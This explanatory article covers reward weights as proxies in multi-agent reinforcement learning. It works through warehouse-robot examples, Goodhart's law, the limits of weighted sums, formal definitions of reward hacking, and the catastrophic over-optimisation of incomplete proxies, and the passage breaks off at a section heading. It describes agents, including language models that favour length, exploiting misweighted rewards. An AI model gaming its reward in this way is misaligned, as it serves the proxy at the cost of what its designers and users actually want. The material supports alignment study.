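# Reward Weights as Proxies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Misspecification, Goodhart's Law and Correction

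## What is a reward weight, and what does it stand for?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each action, an agent receives a number called its reward, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. The reward usually comes from a formula with several terms, such as parcels delivered, collisions and energy used. Each term is multiplied by a reward weight, which determines how heavily it counts. Designers mostly set these weights by hand.

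### Two robots and an aisle

Two warehouse robots, A and B, carry parcels from shelves to a packing station. The state of the warehouse at any moment is where each robot stands, what it carries and which parcels are left. At each step, each robot picks an action, such as moving, lifting or waiting. The state then changes, and each robot gets its reward. A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions. Training starts from a near-random policy and changes it over many runs to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the return is the reward now, plus γ times the next one, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on, where γ is slightly below 1.

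This is an optimisation problem with one robot, but it becomes a Markov game with two. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward for each agent. The return from A's policy now depends on what B does, so one can only evaluate the joint policy, meaning the policies of all the agents together. A solution usually means an equilibrium, which is a joint policy where no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own behaviour. Training may not reach an equilibrium, because each agent's environment keeps changing as the other learns.

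Suppose the robots meet at opposite ends of an aisle with room for one. Each can go or wait. A robot that goes alone delivers its parcel. If both go they bump, and it is a coin toss which of them gets through to deliver. Each robot earns w_1 = 1 for a delivery of its own and w_2, a negative number, for a collision. On average the rewards come out like this:

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0.5 + w_2 each | A gets 1, B gets 0 |
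| A waits | A gets 0, B gets 1 | 0 each |

If the designer sets w_2 = −0.4, going gives a robot more reward than waiting whatever the other robot does (1 against 0 if the other waits, 0.1 against 0 if it goes), so in the only equilibrium both robots go and collide every time. But suppose the designer, on reflection, would consider a collision twice as bad, equivalent to losing 0.8 of a delivery for each robot. Then an encounter in which both go is worth −0.6 to the warehouse, the worst possible outcome, while one in which a single robot gives way is worth 1.

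With w_2 = −0.8 in the reward, driving into an occupied aisle loses 0.3 on average, so giving way becomes the better reply. The switch happens at w_2 = −0.5, though this threshold isn't visible in the formula. Even with the right weight, the robots may still bump into each other often. There are now two equilibria in which one robot yields, and a third in which each robot goes about 77% of the time and they bump in most encounters.

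### The weighted sum

In general the reward of agent i at one step is

r_i = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + … + w_k f_k

where each f is a term that a program can compute from the state and the actions, each w is the weight on that term, and k is the number of terms. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, a position paper in favour of having language models write rewards, use the same form, with task completion and a collision penalty as the terms. They object that it loses much of what people mean by "collaborate efficiently".

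A weight has meaning only relative to the other weights. Shi and Knox (2026) point out in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that only the direction of the weight vector (the list w_1 to w_k) matters. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no preference between behaviours, so setting k weights involves only k − 1 independent choices. These choices set the ratios between weights, which determine how much of one term offsets another. In the aisle, a collision-to-delivery ratio of −0.4 means that one delivery offsets two and a half collisions, while at −0.8 it offsets one and a quarter. A reward with the right terms but the wrong ratios suffers from misweighting. The terms themselves can also be wrong, because a term captures the wrong quantity (an ontological error) or covers too small a part of the world (an error of scope).

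Designers also put weights between agents. Robot A might train on (1 − λ) times its own reward plus λ times B's, where λ sets how much B's payoff counts for A. At λ = 0 each robot trains only on its own reward, and at λ = 0.5 both receive the same number, which makes it a team reward. An individual reward can agree with the group's objective without being identical for every agent. Researchers call it factored when a change in the agent's own action raises it exactly when that change helps the group. In the aisle, with the collision weight still at the mistaken −0.4, any λ above 0.1 makes it better for a robot to wait when the other is already going. A weight between agents can therefore mask an error in a weight between terms, and a designer who only watches the robots would not know which of the two was right. Su and colleagues add that hand-tuned weights between individual and group incentives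 often fail when the mix of agents changes. They don't test this with an experiment, but it is plausible because a weight tuned with particular partners depends on how those partners behave.

A shaping reward is an extra reward meant to speed up learning, such as a small bonus for lifting a parcel. It is not part of the intended objective, so its correct weight relative to a delivery is zero, but designers deliberately set it above zero. Su and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical warehouse in which robots that assemble furniture earn points by picking up and dropping the same screw. Potential-based shaping can prevent this by rewarding only the change in some measure of progress, so that dropping the screw subtracts the points gained by lifting it. The best policy under the original reward then remains the best. Shi and Knox object that ordinary shaping terms add the designer's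 ideas about how to do a task to a reward that should only describe the outcome.

### Why not reward the real thing?

Sometimes a reward for the actual goal comes too late to help much with learning. If the warehouse wants all orders out by the end of the shift, a single reward at that point makes it hard to tell which of several thousand actions helped, and robots that begin by moving at random may never receive it.

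Often nobody can directly measure the objective a reward term stands for. In Shi and Knox's example of an automated car, no sensor measures "minimise passenger discomfort", so their procedure uses a passenger's satisfaction score instead. It represents "minimise collisions" by peak acceleration or jerk. The designer therefore has to guess which measurable term to use, and then how much weight to give it.

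The third reason is specific to groups. Throughput measures the whole warehouse rather than any single robot. The designer can reward every robot with the group's total, but then each robot must work out what its own actions contributed, which is the problem of credit assignment. A robot's actions still affect the total, but with fifty robots the effect of one is hard to pick out from the noise of the other forty-nine. Su and colleagues overstate this difficulty when they write that a team reward gives no gradient for individual improvement. Individual terms with individual weights give a clearer signal, but they are a step further from what the designer cares about.

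Designers commonly set the weights by trial and error. They train the robots, watch them, change a number and train again, and Shi and Knox report that expert practitioners do this too. It therefore helps to distinguish the intended objective, the proxy reward and measured performance. The intended objective is what the whole system should achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down, such as delivering parcels on time, with the goods intact and nobody hurt. The proxy reward is the formula the robots train on. Measured performance is what the designer reads off afterwards, such as parcels per hour and the bumps that a sensor logged, and it is also a proxy. If the sensor registers only hard knocks, a fleet that keeps grazing people's ankles will have a high reward and excellent figures.

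Researchers cannot compute the real objective in experiments either, so they usually use a second formula or model in its place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which concerns language models, uses a "gold" score for this purpose. When researchers report that a proxy lowered the "true" reward, that reward is always such a substitute.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from central banking, and Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, recounted it in a 1997 memoir, *Whither Now?*. Around 1970, Goodhart's research for the Bank found a stable relation between the amount of money people hold, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on lending in 1971 and steering by interest rates. Broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, then grew far faster than the relation predicted.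 Goodhart largely attributes this to banks, now free to compete, offering such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The relation for narrow money held up. Goodhart noticed that in other countries, too, the relation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

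That observation became what Goodhart calls a "jocular footnote" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted 1984), a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The paper deals with Britain's troubled experience with the policy of 1971. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists this one as the first reference to the law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, which is that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

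Goodhart's original claim is narrower than the slogan it became, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. He wrote about a relation that fails, and a relation can fail without leaving anyone worse off. Reward hacking is more serious because the behaviour raises the proxy reward while lowering the intended objective. Goodhart's case is also relevant to groups of agents, because the pressure on the relation worked through banks and their customers, who had purposes of their own.

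Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms by which a metric and a goal come apart. The warehouse supplies an example of each:

- Regressional: picking whatever scores highest also picks whatever got lucky. A designer who tries twenty sets of weights in short test runs and keeps the winner should expect it to do less well from then on.
- Extremal: pushing the metric high leads into conditions where the old relation no longer holds. A collision weight of −0.4 may be right at walking pace, when a bump scuffs a box, and badly wrong at the speeds that training discovers, when a bump topples a shelf.
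- Causal: acting on the metric fails to act on the goal, because the link between them ran through something else. Robots with smooth paths delivered more in the past because clear aisles caused both, so a positive weight on smoothness buys smooth driving and no extra parcels.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals breaks the relation. If the reward puts a large weight on being the last to carry a parcel, B can learn to loiter near the packing station and take parcels over from A.

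*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a causal example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward may come to favour length, and optimising it produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the mechanisms often occur together, and that their categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed. The adversarial category is the least tidy for reinforcement learning because it includes every case where someone steers other agents with incentives, as anyone who writes a reward function does. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cases cobra effects, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

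### Weights as guesses

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, describes Goodhart's law as an amplifier because optimisation enlarges small differences between what people ask for and what they want. A vector of reward weights is a guess about the intended objective, so training pushes agents towards behaviour for which that guess is wrong.

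Training searches for high reward, not for errors in the weights. But a behaviour can earn a high reward either because it is good or because the weights overvalue it, and the more behaviours the search covers, the more likely it is to find an overvalued one. Optimisation pressure is how thorough that search is, and it grows with model size, training time and finer control over actions. Undervaluing a behaviour does less visible harm, because the robots drop it early and nobody sees what it would have been worth. The harm also depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows in a simple model that normally distributed errors cause only a weak effect, while errors with much heavier tails than the goal's can make the highest-scoring options worse as their scores rise.

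The aisle example also shows a problem with the first half of the claim. Suppose a collision really is as bad for each robot as losing 0.3 of a delivery, and the designer sets the weight to exactly −0.3. Each robot still does better by going than by waiting, whatever the other does (0.2 against 0 when the other goes), so both go and collide, and each averages 0.2 per encounter. By taking turns they would average 0.5. This is a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse when all of them do so, and it arises here even though the weight correctly values collisions relative to deliveries. A defender of the claim can reply that the weight on the other robot's payoff was wrong, because it was zero. That may be right, but if every bad equilibrium counts as evidence of a bad weight, no example could disprove the claim.

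## Can any set of weights express what the designer wants?

Calling a reward misweighted assumes that better weights exist, but sometimes none do. This can happen with only two agents and three possible outcomes.

### A fair outcome that no weights pick

Suppose robots A and B can end an episode (one run from start to finish) in three ways: A gets 10 and B gets 0, A gets 0 and B gets 10, or each gets 4. The designer wants the worse-off robot to do as well as possible, so the right outcome is 4 each. If the reward gives A's payoff a weight w between 0 and 1 and B's payoff a weight 1 − w, that outcome scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4 for every w. The other two score 10w and 10(1 − w). These add up to 10, so the larger is always at least 5, and no choice of w makes the right outcome score highest.

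Negative weights would technically work, since −0.5 on each payoff gives −4 for (4,4) and −5 for the others. But the robots would then get more reward for lower payoffs, and would choose (0,0) if they could reach it.

On a graph of A's payoff against B's, (4,4) lies in a dent below the straight line joining the extremes. Maximising a weighted sum means pushing a straight line outwards until it touches the last available point, and that line never touches a point in a dent. If the fair outcome had been (6,6), it would have maximised the weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

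Shi and Knox repeat the usual defence of linear rewards, which is that the terms themselves can be nonlinear. Here, the designer could add a term equal to the smaller of the two payoffs and give it all the weight. This works, but only because the designer has written the intended objective directly into the reward. If the payoffs build up over an episode, the state must also include both running totals.

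Asking people what they prefer may not reveal the problem. Shi and Knox fit weights by asking someone to compare pairs of outcomes, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. If the person prefers (4,4) to (10,0), B's payoff must count at least 1.5 times as much as A's. All such weights rank (0,10) above (4,4), so the person is never asked to compare those two, although they would have chosen (4,4). Shi and Knox count the absence of conflicting answers as an advantage. It is one if the person's preferences are linear, but otherwise the procedure misses the evidence that they aren't.

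### Fair on average or fair every time

The robots could also alternate between the extremes, with A getting 10 in one episode and B getting 10 in the next. Each then averages 5, which is better for both than 4, but in every episode one of them gets nothing. Alternating is an improvement if the robots serve two customers who look only at monthly totals, but not if a customer who gets nothing one day goes without medicine.

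Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, separate the two criteria involved. Let u be the function that turns a list of payoffs into a single utility, in this case the smaller of the two payoffs. The utility of expected returns, u(E[p]), averages the payoffs p over episodes and then applies u. The expected utility of returns, E[u(p)], applies u to each episode and then averages:

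| | Utility of expected returns | Expected utility of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Always (4,4) | 4 | 4 |
| Alternating (10,0) and (0,10) | 5 | 0 |

Rădulescu and colleagues recommend using the utility of expected returns when people care about the average over many plays, and the expected utility of returns when each single play matters. They prove that the two are equivalent when u is linear, so a designer who uses a weighted sum never has to choose between them and may not notice that the choice exists.

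Equal weights don't lead the robots to alternate either. At w = 0.5, the extremes and every mixture of them score 5, so training doesn't favor taking turns over letting A win every time.

### Equilibria with several objectives

So far, one designer has been weighting the payoffs of two agents, but each agent can also have several objectives. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (2025) distinguishes systems in which all agents share a team utility, pursue a social-choice utility that combines everyone's rewards, or each have their own utility. The designer has to choose between these before setting any weights.

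Rădulescu and colleagues study one-shot games in which each agent has its own utility. If agents judge the outcome of each single play, every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium. Applying each agent's utility to each outcome turns the game into an ordinary one, and John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite ordinary game has an equilibrium if the agents may randomise.

When each agent's utility is calculated from its average payoffs, there may be no equilibrium. In the counterexample, two agents each choose left, middle or right, and both receive the same pair of payoffs. If both choose left, the payoffs are (4,0). Each step to the right by either agent moves one unit from the first objective to the second, so if both choose right, the payoffs are (0,4). Agent 1's utility is the sum of the squares of the two averages, which rises as they become more unequal, while agent 2's is their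 product, which is highest when they are equal. Whatever agent 1 does, agent 2 can bring the averages back to (2,2), but agent 1 can then always gain by shifting to one side, so there is no equilibrium for training to reach.

A shared signal can give the game an equilibrium. Suppose an outside device recommends middle to agent 2 and either left (with probability 0.75) or right (0.25) to agent 1. If the device draws this recommendation once and never changes it, neither agent gains by ignoring it. If the device draws a new one each round and the agents care about the average over all rounds, the game again has no equilibrium, not even a correlated one.

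The cause is the shape of the utilities. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) proves that an equilibrium exists under the averages criterion if every utility is continuous and quasiconcave, which roughly means that the agent likes a balanced result at least as much as an extreme one. A utility equal to the smaller of two payoffs meets this condition, but agent 1's sum of squares does not. The paper also shows that a game can have equilibria under each criterion but no joint policy that is an equilibrium under both. Training for one criterion and judging the result by the other is therefore risky.

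Results in this literature are fairly favourable to linear weights. In *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) define a Pareto-Nash equilibrium as a joint policy in which no agent, by changing only its own policy, can improve one of its objectives without worsening another. They prove that every finite Markov game with several objectives has such an equilibrium, and that these equilibria are exactly the ordinary equilibria that arise when each agent uses some set of strictly positive linear weights.

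This is consistent with the (4,4) example because Lin and colleagues evaluate average returns and let agents randomise, which makes the set of achievable average returns convex. If one controller steers both robots and tosses a coin between the extremes, each robot averages 5, so always choosing (4,4) is worse for both. This justifies the weighted sum only for a designer who cares about averages, not for one who minds a zero in any single episode. Lin and colleagues also note that, even with averages, the equilibrium a designer gets depends on the solver as well as on the weights.

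### Is one number enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) started a wider dispute about scalar reward, meaning reward that is a single number, with *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that make up intelligence can arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. They hold that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", among much else. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem, and argue that solutions to specialised problems do not usually generalise.

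Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that lists of rewards are the general case, since a scalar is a list of length one. A method that handles lists therefore also handles single rewards, but not the other way round. They add that weighted sums miss outcomes in dents in the Pareto front, and that no scalar can represent strict priority of one objective over another. An agent that observes only the total also has trouble adapting when the desired trade-off changes, because it never learned what each term contributed.

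The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Silver and colleagues explicitly separate their hypothesis from the older reward hypothesis, which says that rewards can represent all goals. Theirs is about the abilities an agent acquires while pursuing a goal, and they suggest that these may depend little on the particular reward. A squirrel needs perception and memory whether it maximises food or survival time. Even if they are right, this doesn't help the warehouse designer much, since a fleet could become very capable while maximising the wrong weighted sum.

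Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examine the reward hypothesis more precisely in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They study rewards that, like the weighted sums above, depend only on the current step. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole runs, and find that each kind includes tasks that no such reward can express.

One of their examples amounts to taking turns. Suppose a robot crosses two aisles and should give way in exactly one of them, no matter which. For both acceptable policies (go then wait, wait then go) to be optimal, each must earn the highest attainable total, M, so together they earn 2M. Going twice and waiting twice use the same four rewards, so those two policies also earn 2M together. Neither can exceed M, so each earns exactly M. A robot that never gives way therefore scores as well as one that takes turns.

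*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a reward machine can express a ranking of this pattern because it keeps a small record of what has happened so far. Formulas in temporal logic can also express such a ranking, but they fail on some rankings that ordinary rewards can express.

Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set became more different from each other. For a finite environment, their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

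Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if any single reward over the same states ranks all policies as a multi-objective goal does, some weighted sum of the original terms gives the same ranking. A more complex formula over those states therefore can't express a goal that is beyond the reach of weights. Apart from degenerate cases, such goals include helping the worse-off agent, giving one objective strict priority over another, and meeting minimum thresholds.

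The result depends on requiring the reward to rank every policy correctly. If only the best policy has to be right, the designer can make any single fixed, non-random policy optimal, for example by rewarding the robots for each step towards (4,4). Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so what matters is how the reward ranks the imperfect ones. This seems right for reward design, because a designer who can already list the correct action in every state has little need for reinforcement learning.

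*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) gives the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. The designer's preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about how preferences carry over from one time step to the next. The independence axiom matters most for fairness. It requires that someone who prefers X to Y still prefers X when each is mixed with the same chance of Z. A designer who ranks options by the worse-off robot's average violates this axiom. That designer prefers (4,4) to (10,0), but mixing each half and half with (0,10) gives averages of (2,7) and (5,5), which reverses the preference.

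Bowling and colleagues show that constrained objectives can also violate the independence axiom, and conclude that such objectives do not always count as goals in their sense. One can equally conclude that the axiom is too strict, because wanting both robots to do well over a month is an intelligible goal. A designer who instead cares about the worse-off robot in each separate episode does satisfy independence. The only obstacle in that case is that the state does not record how much each robot has earned so far, and adding the running totals to the state removes it.

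### Constraints, priorities and choosing late

A hard constraint replaces a weight with a threshold, such as "maximise A's payoff, provided B's payoff averages at least 4". A common way to train under a constraint is to add B's payoff, times a multiplier, to the reward. The multiplier is raised while B's average is below 4 and lowered while it is above. This multiplier is a weight, but the training process fits it, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

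In the example, training with this multiplier never settles on a good behaviour. (10,0) scores best when the multiplier is below 1 and (0,10) when it is above 1, while (4,4) never scores best. Training can swing between the two extremes, and only a mixture of them meets the constraint exactly, with A averaging 6 and B averaging 4. If the constraint applied to every episode, (4,4) would be the best choice for A, but this multiplier cannot enforce such a constraint. The designer still has to choose what to constrain, the threshold, and whether it applies on average or in every episode, but these choices are easier to discuss than a ratio of weights. A warehouse manager can say how many collisions a month are tolerable without knowing how many parcels a collision is worth.

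Lexicographic priority ranks the objectives and compares policies on the second only when they tie on the first. This suits rules that nobody would trade away, but it can be too strict. If avoiding collisions comes first and deliveries second, a fleet that never moves ranks above a busy fleet with a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. Exact ties are also rare, so lower objectives may hardly count unless the designer sets a tolerance for near-ties, which is another number to choose by hand.

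A small weight on a bounded bonus can imitate a strict priority for correctness. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which studies language-model agents that search for information, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for correctness and adds a bonus for useful retrieval, also between 0 and 1, with a weight of 0.25. A fully correct answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one. But the more correct answer is guaranteed to win only if its correctness score is more than 0.25 higher. An answer that scores 0.5 with the full bonus gets 0.75 in total and beats an answer that scores 0.6 with no bonus. So the weight still sets how much correctness the designer will give up for better searching.

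The designer can also train policies for many trade-offs and pick one after seeing what each achieves. Vamplew and colleagues favour this partly because it lets people change their minds without starting again. Lin and colleagues give the example of traffic signals at neighbouring junctions, where the right balance between throughput and fairness differs between peak and off-peak hours. In their method, the agents first explore without any weights, and an algorithm then computes an equilibrium for any weights someone chooses. The method requires an exact equilibrium solver, which is a strong assumption in a large game.

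Someone must still pick a point on the curve, and if several people have a stake in the outcome, they must agree on one. They can pick only from the points the method shows them. If the designer of the two robots draws the curve by trying every w from 0 to 1 and plotting the winning outcome, it will contain (10,0) and (0,10) but not (4,4), so the designer won't learn from it that (4,4) was possible.

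## When does optimising a slightly wrong reward make things worse?

Suppose now that good weights exist but the designer's weights are slightly off. Whether the error matters depends on which behaviours training can find. Most of the theory concerns a single optimiser, so we treat the warehouse fleet as one agent with one reward until the end of the section.

### How much error a weight can tolerate

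The fleet can follow a careful, brisk or reckless policy. Only a more capable agent discovers a fourth policy, flat-out. The designer cares equally about throughput and safety, so the intended objective gives each a weight of 0.5.

| Policy | Throughput | Safety | Intended objective | Proxy, throughput weight 0.6 | Proxy, throughput weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
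| Brisk | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reckless | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Flat-out | 14 | 0 | 7 | 8.4 | 11.2 |

With a weight w on throughput and 1 − w on safety, careful scores 9 − 3w, brisk scores 8 and reckless scores 1 + 9w. Brisk, the right policy of the three, beats careful when w is above 1/3 and reckless when w is below 7/9, so any weight between about 0.33 and 0.78 selects it. At w = 0.8, reckless beats brisk by only 0.2 on the proxy. The intended objective drops from 8 to 5.5, and the designer could not tell from the proxy scores that the loss is so large.

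A more capable agent can also choose the flat-out policy, which scores 14w. Brisk is still the best policy for the warehouse, but flat-out beats it on the proxy when w exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. A weight of 0.6 that was harmless for the weaker agent is therefore harmful for the stronger one. As long as brisk remains the best policy, each newly discovered policy adds another condition that w must satisfy, so the safe range can shrink but never grow. Tests on a weaker agent can't show where the new limit will be.

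More capability can also improve the outcome. At a weight of 0.8, the weaker agent picks "reckless", which is worth 5.5 to the designer, while the stronger one picks "flat-out", which is worth 7.

### Hackable rewards

One could ask for a proxy that is safe however the search goes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this precise. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

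J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, a switch from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can ever reduce the true return.

Every throughput weight from 1/3 to 2/3 passes this test for the careful, brisk and reckless policies. Between 2/3 and 7/9, brisk still scores highest, but reckless outscores careful. An agent that never found brisk would then move from careful to reckless and do more harm.

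Passing gets much harder once the agent can randomise. A weight of 0.6 passes for the three fixed policies, but fails if the agent can follow brisk with probability p and reckless otherwise. This mixture matches careful on the proxy at p = 0.5, but on the intended objective only at p = 0.8. Between these values, the mixture scores higher than careful on the proxy and lower on the intended objective. At p = 0.65, for instance, it scores 7.44 on the proxy against careful's 7.2, and about 7.1 on the intended objective against careful's 7.5.

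Skalse and colleagues apply the same argument to the general case. Mixtures of the best and worst policies cover every score in between, so any third policy ties with one mixture under the first reward and with one under the second. If those mixtures differ, the two rewards disagree about whether the mixture halfway between them is better than the third policy. The rewards are unhackable only if the two mixtures always coincide, which means both rewards rank all policies identically. The only exception is a reward that gives every policy the same score. A separate proof covers policies that randomise afresh at each step. It also covers the policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy score, so the result still holds when low-scoring policies are excluded.

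For a finite set of policies, however, there is always some non-constant, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward. At a weight of exactly 2/3, for example, careful and reckless tie at 7 and brisk stays on top, so the proxy no longer distinguishes careful from reckless but does not reverse the order of any two policies.

The paper also gives an example where only the weights are wrong. A robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and its proxy reward values each room at 1. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning only the third, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. Equal weights are safe here as long as no room is worth more than the other two combined.

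Hackability is only weak evidence that optimising a reward will cause harm. With randomised policies, a throughput weight of 0.501 is already hackable, yet an agent that fully optimises it over the first three policies chooses brisk. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts behaviours that score low on the proxy and high on the true reward, which training is unlikely to find, as well as the dangerous ones that score high on the proxy and low on the true reward. Their result rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it doesn't measure how likely or how large the harm is.

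### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Training on an imperfect proxy often raises the true return at first. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why it can later fall. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Return is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure, and the reward function gives the direction in which return rises fastest.

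The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. Training on the proxy roughly follows the proxy reward's direction through the interior. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, both returns rise until the path hits a face and has to turn along it. The new direction still raises the proxy return but may lower the true return.

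The four warehouse policies show this turn if choosing between them counts as a single decision, because the occupancy measure is then just the probability of each. Start at 25% each, with a throughput weight of 0.6, and follow the steepest path:

| Point on the path | Proxy score | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|
| All four equally likely | 7.50 | 7.00 |
| Reckless reaches zero | 8.04 | 7.45 |
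| Careful reaches zero too | 8.24 | 7.40 |
| Always flat-out | 8.40 | 7.00 |

At first, most of the gain comes from dropping reckless, which is bad under both the proxy and the true reward. Once reckless is gone, any further probability has to come from careful, and most of it goes to flat-out, which is worse for the warehouse than careful.

The relevant angle is between the two rewards, not between their weight vectors. An angle of zero means the rewards rank every policy identically. The weight vectors (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) are only 11 degrees apart, but for these four policies the rewards are 46 degrees apart because the policies differ so much in throughput. The same error in a weight can therefore be minor in one environment and serious in another.

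Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true return peaks and then falls as optimisation pressure increases. They used small simulated environments: grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and randomly generated transitions. They made proxies by blending each true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. The true return fell after an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This shows that the effect doesn't require a contrived environment, but it doesn't estimate the rate for rewards that people write, because a designer's mistakes aren't random blends.

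They also derive a stopping rule. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance moved in occupancy space drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow, after projection onto the directions in which occupancy can vary. Until then, no step can have reduced any true reward within angle θ of the proxy. In the warehouse, the rate of proxy gain falls to 56% of its initial value at the first turn. With θ at 46 degrees, the threshold is 72% of the initial rate, so training stops at 7.45, the peak of the path. If the designer sets θ too low, at 30 degrees, the threshold is 50% and training continues past the peak.

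In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also stopped some improvements. The average loss ranged from 10% of the true reward in the random environments to 44% on the cliff grids, because the rule stops when any reward within the angle could start to fall, even though most would have kept rising. Stopping early also can't produce a policy that isn't on the optimisation path. In the warehouse, always choosing brisk is worth 8, which is more than any point on the path.

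### Terms left out

Omitting a term from the reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this case with a recommender system that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers value the sum of all four but include only the first two in the proxy. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

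Suppose the two rewarded terms start at 1 and the two omitted terms at 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. If training raises the rewarded terms by lowering the omitted ones equally, the total rises to 20, when all four terms equal 5, then falls to about 14 as the omitted terms reach zero. Even a small weight on the omitted terms would have limited the damage. Full optimisation gives a total of about 19 if they have half their proper weight, and 15.5 if they have a tenth. Behaviour shifts gradually here because the possible trade-offs form a smooth curve, whereas in the warehouse example it could only jump from one policy to another.

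Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation of an incomplete proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also show that the overall result becomes arbitrarily bad under two conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit and requires a larger sacrifice of the others. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition matters in practice because a natural floor limits the loss. A warehouse, for example, can break only the goods it holds. In their model, holding the omitted attributes constant or letting a person revise the proxy as conditions change avoids the problem.

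In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report that Neth, who reviewed this result, objected that it covers only proxies that ignore some attributes. A proxy can also respond to all the attributes but in too simple a way, which describes misweighting better. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which such a proxy can also be catastrophic, meaning that unlimited optimisation drives the true value to its minimum.

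They also show that in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, a proxy that misjudges a single state can be catastrophic. They illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent sets two switches. Its values match people's for three of the four settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. They prove that such a proxy exists but don't address how often one would arise. A weighted sum of a few terms can't easily go wrong in just one state, because a wrong weight changes the score of every state where that term is nonzero. Such a sum could rank the crash highest only if one of its terms rewarded the crash.

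*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how capability matters when rewards are fixed and depend only on outcomes. Under its conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, sufficiently capable optimisation is catastrophic, and limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The warehouse with a weight of 0.6 is a mild version of this, since the weaker agent delivers 8 and the stronger one 7. The paper's much stronger conclusion assumes that the vast majority of outcomes are worth almost nothing, so an agent powerful enough to bring about any outcome will reach a bad one unless its reward contains an enormous amount of information. That may be right for an agent that can rearrange the world, but it is a poor description of robots that can only drive around a building.

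### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

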